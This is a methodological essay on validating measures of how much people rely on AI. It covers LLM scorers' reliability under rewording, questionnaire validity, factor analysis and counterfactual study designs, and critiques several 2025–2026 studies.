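Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, give a better example of how to test an automated scorer. They divided 15 call-centre conversations into 552 segments and had three language models rate each segment four times on 213 measures of, for example, the caller's emotion, engagement and style of thinking. For each measure and model, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run and for the average of four runs.

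By the Spearman-Brown formula, a measure with a single-run reliability of 0.70 reaches 0.90 when averaged over four runs. The higher figure is relevant only to someone who runs the scorer four times and averages the scores. In this study, 31 of the 213 measures had a single-run ICC of at least 0.90 in all three models, and 89 did so after averaging.

Krzemińska and colleagues then tested whether the models produced the same values. Only 9 of the 31 measures showed near-ideal agreement between every pair of models. For the other 22, values were highly repeatable within each model, but at least one pair of models differed noticeably.

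Padmakumar and colleagues could do a similar analysis with their existing five runs, reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement and the average and largest change in a person's score. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports both group and individual results for an AI that marked the same examination four times. The average mark stayed between 15.09 and 15.18 out of 40, and the ICC was 0.99, so individual students' marks were consistent too.

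The ICC, too, should be reported alongside other measures. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three language models each score 996 short student answers three times. GPT's single-run ICC was .935, but only 36% of its scores were identical from one run to another. The average difference was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 4. Such differences matter little for ranking the answers but could matter a great deal near a pass mark.

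Zhao and Li also found that models can rank answers similarly even when one is stricter. Scores from GPT and Qianwen correlated at .90, but with the same cutoff, GPT recognised 69% of the correct answers and Qianwen only 50%. A firm that changed the model behind its reliance score but kept its old cutoff could likewise flag more or fewer people even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

### Separating the edit from the scorer's own noise

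Language models often give different answers to the same request, so a change in score after rewording may have nothing to do with the rewording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore asked each model to judge every item four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. They subtracted the agreement between repeats of the same wording from the agreement between different wordings. If a model's judgments agree 95% of the time under the same wording and 88% under different wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 7 percentage points.

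The subtraction can mislead when the scorer is very noisy, because its agreement with itself is already low and can't fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the difference when a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. In one comparison, a model seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent system than when they called it directly, but only because it agreed with itself much less often inside the agent system.

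Highly repeatable verdicts can still change when the wording does. In Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' *MAWILE* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B compared pairs of answers to search questions. It changed its verdict in at most 0.4% of exact repeats, but in 13.8% to 16.0% of cases after edits that preserved the meaning.

None of the five offloading runs was described as an exact repeat of another, so they can't separate the effect of each change from ordinary variation between runs. They also started after the software had divided the recordings into steps. That division affects both n and m, so a fuller test would start from the raw clicks and screenshots.

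### Designing harder tests

The sensitivity test would be more informative if the edits came from a source independent of the scorer. For the offloading score, programmers without AI could do some of the AI-assisted steps, and researchers could insert recordings of their work. Suppose the language model estimated 9 steps for a job that took a person 5. In the 10-step example, the score after the edit would be 4/18 = 0.22, instead of the 0.18 that the formula implies. If the score consistently fell by less than the formula implies over many edits, this would suggest that the model overestimates the work people would have done without AI.

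A perturbation test may need more than one independent editor. Hassell and colleagues used two language models to make edits and found that the choice of editor changed the rate at which judges detected worsened answers by an average of 7.5 percentage points, but changed the results of their stability tests by only 0.5 points. They had a third model check the edits that required judgement, and discarded those that did not work as intended.

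Such checks matter because a faulty edit can make a sound measure look faulty. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one supposedly equivalent instruction had reversed the meaning of the answers. Rewording "edited the stylesheet" as "opened the stylesheet, changed the margins and saved it" could change how large the step seems, so a change in the offloading score would not necessarily be an error.

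Another useful edit changes the volume of activity but not reliance. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes a comparable test for language models that grade text, in which repeated sentences make an answer longer and worse. A grader that prefers the padded answer is rewarding length. For reliance, a researcher could split one request to a chatbot into three messages that ask for the same thing. In the 10-step example, this might turn the first AI-assisted step into three. If the language model assigned each of them the full 9 replacement steps, n would be 12 and m would be 40, and the score would rise from 0.55 to 0.70 even though the person had handed over no more work.

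Testing edits of several sizes is stricter than testing one, especially if the researcher predicts how much the score should change. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested four measures of failure in teams of AI agents by applying low, medium and high levels of pressure. All four moved in the expected direction, but for one the correlation was only 0.146 (95% confidence interval −0.023 to 0.308), so checking only the direction of change is a weak test. The offloading test used three levels, and the formula also predicts the size of the change. Going from 5% to 20% of steps should have quadrupled the fall, but the reported fall less than doubled.

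Researchers should also decide what counts as a pass before they see the results. In one demonstration, Hassell and colleagues counted a score on a 10-point scale as changed only if it moved by more than one point. Reordering the grading criteria changed 15.9% of scores by more than that, compared with 4.0% when nothing was altered. Padmakumar and colleagues set no such limit and described the differences between their runs as minimal. A firm that sends people on a course if they score above 0.55 might reasonably require that no more than 2 in 40 people cross that cutoff after an irrelevant edit.

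Edited records can test only the scoring method. To test whether a score follows behaviour, researchers have to change real people's situation. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, used data from a chess experiment in which the AI's advice got worse at a known point. Performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered. Liu used people's unaided performance as a placebo check, since worse advice should not affect it directly. The study measured performance, not reliance, but the same design would suit a two-stage study of reliance. Once people notice that the AI has become less accurate, they should switch to its answers less often, while the accuracy of their initial answers should stay about the same.

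### Is stability a kind of validity?

Padmakumar and colleagues, like Ryan and colleagues before them, present sensitivity and stability together as construct validity. Both papers cite Campbell and Fiske's 1959 method, which compares different traits across different ways of measuring them. Neither the sensitivity test nor the stability test makes that comparison, but sensitivity still belongs under construct validity because any theory of reliance predicts that people who hand over less work rely less. The offloading test's weakness is that this prediction also follows from the measure's formula.

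Most of the stability runs are better described as reliability tests. Scoring the same recordings with another reasoning setting or slightly different wording estimates how much measurement error the scorer adds. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly treats tests that add typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms as checks on a judge's reliability, but considers a restructured prompt a new instrument that needs its own evaluation.

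Replacing the language model is harder to classify as a test of reliability or validity. Agreement between the two models is evidence of reliability if they are like two raters trained to do the same job, but closer to evidence of validity if they are different methods of measurement, a comparison Krzemińska and colleagues make. But models from the same company may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped models by company in their main analysis for this reason, and two of their four claims did not hold in that analysis. Both models in the offloading test came from OpenAI, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the replacement steps are right.

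A score's stability under an edit can support its validity when the edit tests a specific rival explanation. For example, the offloading score might mostly reflect how people divide their requests into messages. If the score stayed the same when researchers split the messages, that would be evidence against this explanation. Rewording the steps does not test a rival explanation of this kind, and even a program that gave everyone a score of 0.40 would pass.

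## Comparing a measure with questionnaires and other measures

Researchers compare a reliance score with other measures to look for convergent evidence, which is a high correlation with measures of the same thing, and discriminant evidence, which is a low correlation with measures of different things. A reliance score needs both. A program that gave everyone a score of 0.40 would lack convergent evidence, because a constant can't correlate with anything. A score that correlated well with other reliance scores but equally well with typing speed might only be measuring how fast people work.

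### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 Campbell and Fiske pointed out that two scores can correlate just because they come from the same method. For example, someone who tends to tick the high end of a scale will do so on every questionnaire, whatever the subject. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods in the same people, and setting out all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

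In the following invented example, 200 people take part in a two-stage study. The behavioural measure of reliance is the switch fraction, and the behavioural measure of trust is the share of a small bonus that people bet on the AI's next answer being right, before they see the answer. Everyone also fills in one questionnaire about how much they relied on the AI and another about how much they trust it. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

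| | Reliance, behaviour | Trust, behaviour | Reliance, self-report | Trust, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, behaviour | (0.70) | | | |
| Trust, behaviour | 0.30 | (0.75) | | |
| Reliance, self-report | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Trust, self-report | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

The convergent evidence in this example is the correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait, which is 0.45 for reliance and 0.40 for trust. Both correlations meet Campbell and Fiske's criteria because they are well above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are both 0.20.

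Correlations between different measures of the same trait should also be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The two behavioural measures meet this requirement, with a correlation of 0.30, but the two questionnaires don't, with a correlation of 0.60. A person's answers about reliance predict their answers about trust better than they predict how often the person switches. Measurement error can't explain this, because the correlation between the questionnaires is still higher after correction with the attenuation formula, at 0.69 compared with 0.58 between the two measures of reliance. People may be answering both questionnaires based on how much they like AI in general.

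A researcher with only the questionnaires might take the 0.60 correlation as good convergent evidence. Questionnaires about dependence on AI carry this risk. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly test the convergent validity of these scales by correlating them with trust in AI and general technology use. When those scores also come from questionnaires, the shared method may account for part of the agreement.

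The bet is a debatable measure of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that studies which measure only behaviour do not measure trust itself. On that view, the bet is at best an indirect sign of trust, and a low correlation with the questionnaire would not necessarily count against the questionnaire.

### Where the items come from

Many scales of AI dependence began as scales of addiction to the internet or smartphones. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) describes how this worked for a scale translated into Turkish for the study. The scale's original developers drew up 30 items from the literature on technology addiction and revised them to suit AI systems that produce content and help with decisions. They dropped tolerance, a standard sign of addiction in which people need more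 and more of something, because people who get more efficient at using AI do not necessarily show it. They also dropped mood regulation, which overlapped with negative consequences. The final scale has 11 items on preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal.

AIDep-22, a scale for Chinese undergraduates, is broader. According to He and colleagues, it has four dimensions: emotional dependence, functional dependence (using AI to carry out tasks), cognitive dependence (leaving the harder thinking to AI) and loss of control. The functional and cognitive dimensions are closest to reliance.

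Questionnaire developers usually ask experts to review the items. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, did this for a questionnaire about trust. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write 60 items and used software to cut them to 28. Ten experts then rated how relevant each item was, and Kopka and colleagues kept the ten items that at least nine experts considered relevant. On average, 99% of the experts rated a kept item as relevant. Because this high average comes from the same ratings used to select the items, only a new panel could confirm it.

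### What factor analysis can and can't show

Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying factors can account for the correlations between items. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and then checks how well that model fits the data. An item's loading measures how strongly it is related to its factor. The square of a standardised loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor explains.

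Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, tested a Spanish version of the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale on 200 students in Paraguay. The statements below are shortened English translations of theirs.

| Statement | Loading |
|---|---|
| Life without AI chatbots would be uncomfortable | 0.87 |
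| I prefer spending time on chatbots to other people or activities | 0.81 |
| I would feel anxious or uncomfortable if I couldn't use them | 0.79 |
| I need to open a chatbot before I start work | 0.74 |
| I turn to chatbots even for tasks I could easily do alone | 0.72 |
| I spend more and more time using them | 0.71 |
| Without them, I would find it hard to get the information I need | 0.70 |
| I keep them open in the background | 0.54 |

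The factor explains 76% of the variance in the first item and 29% in the last. A single-factor model fitted well on the CFI (0.994, where above 0.95 is good) but less well on the RMSEA (0.081, 90% confidence interval 0.050 to 0.111, where lower is better). Barrios and colleagues set the limit for an acceptable RMSEA at 0.08 in their methods but at 0.10 in their results. The confidence interval includes both limits, so it is unclear from these data whether the fit is acceptable.

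Even a perfect fit would show only that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, not what the common factor is. The three statements with the highest loadings are about discomfort without chatbots and preferring them to other company. The statement closest to reliance, about getting help with easy tasks, has the fifth-highest loading. Barrios and colleagues describe the scale as also covering excessive trust in chatbots' answers, but none of the eight statements is about whether the person believes or checks those answers.

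### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of internal consistency, or how far the items in a scale vary together. For a scale with k items:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. In the Paraguayan data, the item variances add up to 25.6 and the variance of the total score is 112.4, so alpha is 8/7 × (1 − 25.6/112.4) = 0.88. Barrios and colleagues report 0.833, which may be a misprint for 0.883.

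Asking nearly the same question several times can produce a high alpha. The trust half of the TAIGHA questionnaire includes "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice" and "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." The five trust items have an average correlation of 0.75, which gives an alpha of 0.94. Five more varied items with an average correlation of 0.40 would have an alpha of 0.77, but they might cover trust better. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that the high correlations suggest a narrow measure.

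Alpha is calculated from a single session, so it doesn't measure whether scores are stable over time. The Generative AI Dependency Scale had alphas of 0.92 to 0.93 and a retest reliability of 0.87 after a week. Its scores are far more repeatable than most behavioural scores of advice taking, though this may be partly because people remember and repeat their earlier answers.

### Comparing groups

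One group may score higher than another on a questionnaire only because its members understand the items differently. For example, programmers whose employer has built its workflow around an AI tool may agree with the item "I would find it hard to work without AI" because it is a fact about their job. Teachers who are just as dependent may disagree because their school has no such system. The programmers would then have a higher average score without being more dependent.

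Tests of measurement invariance check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. They fit the same model to each group and add requirements one at a time. First, the items must belong to the same factors, and then they must also have the same loadings. Next, people with the same level of the factor must give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in. Strict invariance also requires the items to have the same error variance in each group.

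Alkan and colleagues found strict invariance in all the groupings they examined among 640 people in Turkey. This supports comparing average scores between, for example, men and women. The evidence is weaker for the smallest groups, such as the 39 people with advanced knowledge of AI and the 48 who did not use it, because a test on so few people can easily miss a real difference. Invariance also doesn't show that the scale measures dependence, because a scale that measured anxiety equally well in every group would pass the same tests.

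### Do the items measure reliance or distress?

The main objection to adapting addiction scales, made by He et al., is that the adapted scales may not capture what is distinctive about AI, such as handing over thinking or trusting fluent answers too much. He et al. also warn that scales of problematic ChatGPT use may make frequent academic use look like a disorder, and that calling it one would require evidence of impairment.

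The scales' defenders reply that they meant to measure dependence, not frequent use. Alkan and colleagues define dependency as a perceived difficulty in functioning, thinking or completing tasks without generative AI. By that definition, the scale should cover discomfort when the AI is unavailable. Barrios and colleagues likewise distinguish dependence from ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as clarifying a concept or getting feedback on an essay.

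This is a good defence of the scales as measures of dependence, but accepting it means accepting that they do not measure reliance. Ben, the office worker who sends the chatbot's drafts unchanged to save time, would disagree with most of the statements in the table above, so he would score low even though most of his work that week came from the AI.

The objection is weaker if it means that the scales just measure general unhappiness. In the Paraguayan study, dependence scores correlated at only 0.07 with anxiety and 0.10 with depressive symptoms. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.21 and 0.24, so neither kind of symptom is likely to account for more than about 6% of the variance in dependence scores. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored 3 points higher on a scale from 8 to 56, but the association was not significant after adjusting for age, sex, type of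 university and field of study.

*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found a significant positive association in a survey of 400 Chinese students. However, it measured anxiety about AI itself, such as the fear that AI will make one's skills worthless. Someone can have that fear without being anxious in general, so the two studies don't conflict. Wu and colleagues interpret dependence as a way of coping with the anxiety. A survey at one point in time can't show that, and some of the association may come from measuring both with questionnaires.

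A questionnaire about reliance needs items on what people hand over to AI and what they check. Researchers could report the functional and cognitive parts of AIDep-22 separately from the emotional ones, although He and colleagues note that the scale still needs to be tested against behaviour. They also describe a Scale of Reliance Behaviors, which distinguishes reflective, cautious, reckless and collaborative ways of using AI to solve problems. This scale is closer to reliance than AIDep-22, but it describes people's strategies better than the amount of work they hand over.

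### Trust and distrust

The trust questionnaire that researchers use most for AI is a 12-item scale with seven positive items and five negative ones. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for automated systems. They found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that the two were opposite ends of a single scale.

Scharowski and colleagues tested a trust scale by showing 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two AIs behaved badly. The bad chatbot, for instance, stated that 50 is larger than 5,000. Trust scores were much lower when an AI behaved badly. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 out of 7 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not.

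A single factor fitted the answers to the 12 items poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.157. Separate factors for trust and distrust lowered it to 0.103, much better but still above the 0.06 limit that Scharowski and colleagues had adopted. They recommend reporting separate trust and distrust scores instead of reversing the negative items and averaging all 12.

The choice can matter for individuals. Suppose a person who has never used a chatbot averages 2 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items. Another person has seen a chatbot do some things very well and others very badly, and averages 4 for trust and 4.8 for distrust. With the distrust items reversed, both get an overall score of 3.67, although the first has no opinion and the second has strong reasons for both trust and distrust.

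Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the second of the two factors, distrust, may partly reflect how people respond to negative wording, because all the trust items are positive and all the distrust items are negative. The TAIGHA questionnaire has the same design. Its trust and distrust factors correlate at −0.84, so they overlap a great deal, even though two factors fit the data better than one.

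The participants only watched videos, so the experiment can't show whether people with higher trust scores rely more on an AI. Testing that requires a study that records both what people report and what they do with the AI's output.

### How well do answers match behaviour?

Kopka and colleagues gave 385 people in the UK a description of a medical problem and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read advice from an AI, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. In the 146 cases where the advice contradicted the person's first choice, the researchers counted switching to the AI's recommendation as reliance.

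Padmakumar and colleagues surveyed the 40 programmers in their study after the task. The programmers rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted the AI's output, how much the finished project felt like their own, and how the thinking had been divided between them and the AI.

| Questionnaire | Behavioural measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust | Followed health advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
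| TAIGHA distrust | Followed health advice | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale | Followed health advice | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General propensity to trust technology | Followed health advice | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |
| Division of thinking | Offloading score | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.51 |
| Ownership of the project | Offloading score | −0.37 | −0.61 to −0.07 |
| Trust in the AI's output | Offloading score | −0.07 | −0.37 to 0.25 |

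The intervals for the offloading score are approximate and follow from the correlations and the sample of 40.

The highest correlation for trust, 0.35, is useful for research but far too low for judging individuals. If half of the 146 people changed their minds, and trust scores were roughly normal in both groups, a randomly chosen person who followed the advice would have a higher trust score than one who didn't about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) reported the correlation as 0.37 in a preprint with the same title and described it in the abstract as convergent evidence. In the published version they treat it as criterion validity, which is more consistent with treating trust and reliance as separate things.

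Kopka and colleagues also conclude that their questionnaire is more strongly associated with reliance than the older general scale. The difference between the two correlations, 0.35 and 0.24, is suggestive, but a standard test for comparing correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about 0.09. Kopka and colleagues also appear to have scored the older scale as a single total, which Scharowski and colleagues advise against and which may have lowered its correlation with reliance.

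Participants filled in the questionnaires after making their final choice. Someone who has just followed advice may report trusting it to seem consistent, which would raise the correlation. Each person also saw only one of 27 medical problems. If the advice was more convincing for some problems than others, people who got the more convincing advice would trust it more and be more likely to follow it, even if everyone were equally trusting by nature.

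Comparing the distrust score with a measure of something unrelated is a useful check of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed. Distrust correlated at 0.25 with how mentally demanding people found the task and at −0.19 with following the advice. These correlations are too close in size to say confidently which is stronger, but a distrust score should correlate more strongly with behaviour than with a questionnaire meant to measure something else.

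Questionnaires may match behavior more closely when they ask about a specific habit and researchers compare the answers with that habit. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item scale of people's tendency to check AI output, learn how AI works and reflect on relying on it. In the last of their six studies, people with higher scores checked claims more often and in more ways during a fact-checking task with ChatGPT, and judged more accurately whether the claims were true. This is good evidence for the scale, but checking is only one part of reliance, since a person can check everything carefully and still leave most of the work to AI.

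### Why are the correlations so low?

One explanation is that the questionnaires and the behavioural scores measure different things, which is very plausible for trust. If so, the correlation of −0.07 between trust and the offloading score is not a defect and could even count as discriminant evidence. But a researcher who would accept either a high or a low correlation as support has not tested anything. Scharowski and colleagues avoided this problem by registering their expected pattern of correlations before they collected data. Padmakumar and colleagues note that their result is contrary to earlier research, which found that trust and reliance were related.

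The explanation is less convincing for the question about thinking. The offloading score is meant to reflect cognitive effort, so it should correlate strongly with people's own estimates of who did the thinking. If the correlation is really close to 0.23, either people are poor judges of their own effort or counting steps is a poor way to measure it. There is also some doubt about the sign, because people were asked what percentage of the thinking they did themselves "vs. the model", and the paper does not specify whether higher numbers meant more thinking by the person or by the AI. The positive correlation supports the score only if they meant more thinking by the AI, as the paper's interpretation implies.

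Noise in the behavioural scores is another explanation, and it applies to the health study, where each person's reliance was a single yes-or-no decision. If people's true rates of following advice have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier examples, one decision has a reliability of about 0.09. Even a perfect measure of a person's general tendency could then correlate with that decision at no more than √0.09 = 0.30. The correlation of 0.07 for general propensity to trust is therefore weak evidence that this trait is unimportant. The TAIGHA correlation of 0.35 is above the limit, which makes sense if the scale also measures people's reactions to the particular advice they read, as intended.

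The noise in the offloading score is unknown. If the score and the question about thinking each had a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.23 would correspond to a more respectable true correlation of about 0.38. A study would still need nearly 150 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23.

The remaining explanation is restricted range. Of the 40 programmers, 35 rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, so there was little variation in trust for the offloading score to be related to. If r is the correlation in a wider population and u is the standard deviation in the sample divided by the one in that population, the expected correlation in the sample is:

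restricted correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The programmers' trust ratings probably had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the standard deviation among programmers in general were 1.1, a correlation of 0.35 would shrink to about 0.23 in this sample. That is just below 0.25, the upper limit of the interval around the observed correlation of −0.07. Restricted range and chance could therefore hide a moderate relationship between trust and the offloading score, but probably not a strong one.

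The offloading score's correlation with reported ownership, −0.37, is the best evidence that the score agrees with what people report. Differences in deadline may explain part of this correlation, because some programmers had one hour and others had four. A short deadline could both increase reliance and reduce people's sense of ownership, even if neither affected the other. Calculating the correlation separately for each deadline would show whether it holds among people who had the same amount of time.

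The offloading score agrees much better with other measures of AI use, such as the share of time spent with the tool. Padmakumar and colleagues describe these correlations as strong, but the scores all come from the same recordings, so a recording that missed some of a person's AI use would tend to lower several scores at once. Campbell and Fiske designed their multitrait-multimethod matrix to reveal this pattern of high correlations within one method and low correlations between methods.

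A fuller study could separate the three explanations by recording each person on at least two tasks to estimate the noise, recruiting people who distrust AI as well as enthusiasts, and asking several questions about reliance and several about trust. Half of the participants could answer the trust questions before the task and half afterwards, which would show how far people adjust their answers to fit what they have just done.

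## Checking a measure when there is no gold standard

Two measures of reliance can agree and both be wrong. A stronger check is to compare a score with the difference the AI made to someone's work.

### The missing counterfactual

For one person doing one task, the difference is:

effect of the AI = result with the AI − result without it

Reliance has no gold standard because measuring it means comparing the result a person reaches with an AI system to the result the same person would have reached without it, and only one of the two ever exists. The result could be an answer, a number of steps or a mark for quality. Statisticians call the missing result the counterfactual, and its absence the fundamental problem of causal inference.

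Repeating the task doesn't solve the problem, because people remember what they did. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study in which 21 doctors diagnosed bowel lesions in 504 video clips without an AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same clips with it at least two weeks later. Few people could remember hundreds of clips for that long, but some doctors may have become more skilled in the meantime or changed their minds on a second viewing. The method fails altogether for longer tasks. A programmer who has built a recipe website with an AI's help, for example, will still know how to build it two weeks later.

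A person's average over many small tasks is easier to estimate. In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes*, Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024) had 153 people choose repeatedly between two cards, some of which paid out more often than others. A computer produced advice on every trial but showed it on only 60% of them. People chose the recommended card 66% of the time when they could see the advice and 48% of the time when they couldn't. The 18-point gap is an estimate of how much the advice changed their choices. Individual people's gaps were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.73 between two adjacent days.

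This method assumes that advice on one trial doesn't affect later trials where the advice is hidden. That is doubtful here, because following good advice could teach people which cards paid out. They would then choose those cards without advice too, making the gap between trials with and without advice too small.

Longer tasks require other substitutes for the missing result:

| Substitute | What researchers compare | Main assumption |
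|---|---|---|
| Groups expected to differ | Scores of two groups | One group really does rely more |
| Initial answer | A person's answers before and after advice | Giving the first answer doesn't change the second |
| Control group | People with and without the AI | The groups are otherwise alike |
| Planted error | How often the AI's mistake turns up in people's work | Few people would make that mistake alone |
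| Withdrawal | Work before and after losing the tool, or with and without it | The loss reflects earlier reliance |

### Groups expected to differ

If there is good reason to think that one group relies on AI more than another, a valid measure should give the first group a higher average score. This check does not require knowing any individual's true reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues tested the offloading score this way in their deadline experiment.

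The study recruited 44 freelance developers in the United States, randomly assigned them to a deadline of one hour or four hours, and kept 40 for the analysis. Each developer built one of four small web applications (a break timer, a recipe finder, a board for arranging pictures or a project planner) with any AI tools they liked. Five developers did each task under each deadline.

| Measure | 1 hour | 4 hours | p |
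|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps involving AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

As predicted, the offloading score was higher with the short, one-hour deadline, by 0.143 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.26). The correlation between the score and the deadline was 0.37, with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.61, so the true relationship could be anything from slight to strong. The one-hour group also had the higher average on each of the four tasks, which would happen about one time in 16 if deadlines had no effect.

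The labels for how people used the AI's output are consistent with this. People with one hour reused the output directly in 25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for people with four hours.

Padmakumar and colleagues excluded four people for unusual behaviour, such as finishing in under ten minutes or not using any AI, which could have affected the result. Someone who chooses not to use AI has a genuine reliance score of zero, so a study that measures reliance should keep them in the analysis. If two of the four had been in the one-hour group and had used no AI, including them would have lowered that group's average to 0.41 and raised the p-value to about 0.11. If they had been in the four-hour group instead, including them would have made the result stronger.

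### Did the other measures fail the test?

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that the offloading score is more sensitive than the measures they compared it with, because it alone differed significantly between the deadlines. This doesn't follow, since one result can be significant and another not significant, even if the two hardly differ.

Padmakumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.17 between the share of code and the deadline, with a p-value of 0.072. These figures don't match, because with 40 people that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. The offloading score's correlation with the deadline is 0.37. If the two measures correlate at 0.6 with each other, a test of the difference between 0.37 and 0.29 gives a p-value of about 0.56. Even with 0.17 in place of 0.29, the test gives about 0.15.

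The share of code attributed to AI may also have been a weak measure to compare against. The researchers put it at only 5% to 15%, which seems low for people who had chosen their own AI tools and could use them throughout. Their method relied partly on finding pasted text, so it may have missed code that a tool wrote directly into a file.

The share of steps involving AI is a more serious alternative to the offloading score. It separated the groups almost as well, with a p-value that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Padmakumar and colleagues report it to describe the recordings and don't include it among the competing measures. Unlike the offloading score, it doesn't require a language model to estimate how a person would have worked without AI.

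The offloading score depends on this share and on k, the average number of human steps that replace each AI-assisted one. The group averages imply a k of about 6.0 for the one-hour group and 5.6 for the four-hour group. If k had been 5.8 for both, the scores would still have been about 0.44 and 0.32. These figures are rough because they treat each group as one average person, but they suggest that most of the difference in scores came from the share of steps. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the method detects AI use, but it provides little evidence about whether the replacement steps are right.

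The difference in the share of steps also has more than one explanation. The two groups had nearly the same number of AI-assisted steps, 17 with the short deadline and 18 with the long one, but the four-hour group did more steps by hand, 157 compared with 132. Some of these may have been extra testing and polishing. If a recording has 150 steps, 17 of them AI-assisted, and each of those 17 would have taken eight steps by hand, the score is 0.44. If the programmer then spends 26 more steps polishing the page by hand, the score falls to 0.40 because the AI did a smaller fraction of the work, even though the programmer handed over just as much.

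### Does a deadline raise reliance?

A test based on group differences also depends on the expected difference being real. Padmakumar and colleagues base their prediction for programmers on earlier studies of time pressure, including one on matching faces, one on medical images, and one by Swaroop and colleagues. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) point out in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* that the Swaroop study looked at whether people agreed with an AI's recommendations in tasks with fixed choices, which they consider a different mechanism from open-ended work. The prediction therefore rests partly on the kind of measure that the offloading score was meant to improve on.

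Time pressure doesn't always have the expected effect, either. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 485 people reasoning questions and an optional chatbot, with either 30 seconds per question or no time limit. People with the time limit used the chatbot on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% for the others. When they used it, they followed its correct answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%) and its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%).

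This is probably because typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of 30 seconds. A deadline should increase reliance only when using the AI is faster than working without it. Using it is plausibly faster for building a web application in an hour, so the prediction may well be right for the programmers, but the older studies can't establish it.

A better test would use a contrast that separates reliance from other things the score might measure. For example, researchers could give half of the programmers an agent that builds a whole feature from one request, and the other half a chatbot that only answers questions. The agent group should rely more on AI while sending fewer messages, so a score that mostly counted messages would wrongly be lower for that group.

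### An initial answer

A two-stage design uses a person's initial answer as a substitute for the answer they would have given without the AI. This is the only common substitute that provides a comparison for each person on each task, and using it requires several assumptions.

Measuring reliance by comparing people's answers before and after advice assumes that they try as hard on the first answer as they would if no advice were coming. Someone who expects help may give a quick guess first, which makes the advice look more influential than it would be on a considered answer.

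Counting a switch to the AI's answer as reliance assumes that the person wouldn't have switched without the advice. Researchers can test this by having a separate group answer twice without advice. Suppose 30% of people switch to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, and 8% of the no-advice group switch to the same answer on a second look. The advice then accounts for only about 22 of the 30 percentage points.

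The hardest assumption to defend, which Schoeffer and colleagues challenged, is that giving an initial answer doesn't change how people respond to the advice. Researchers can test it by randomly assigning whether people give an initial answer. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, which Berger and colleagues describe, people predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. Some saw the computer's prediction at the start, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. Comparing the two groups' final answers shows how much committing to an initial answer affects the final one.

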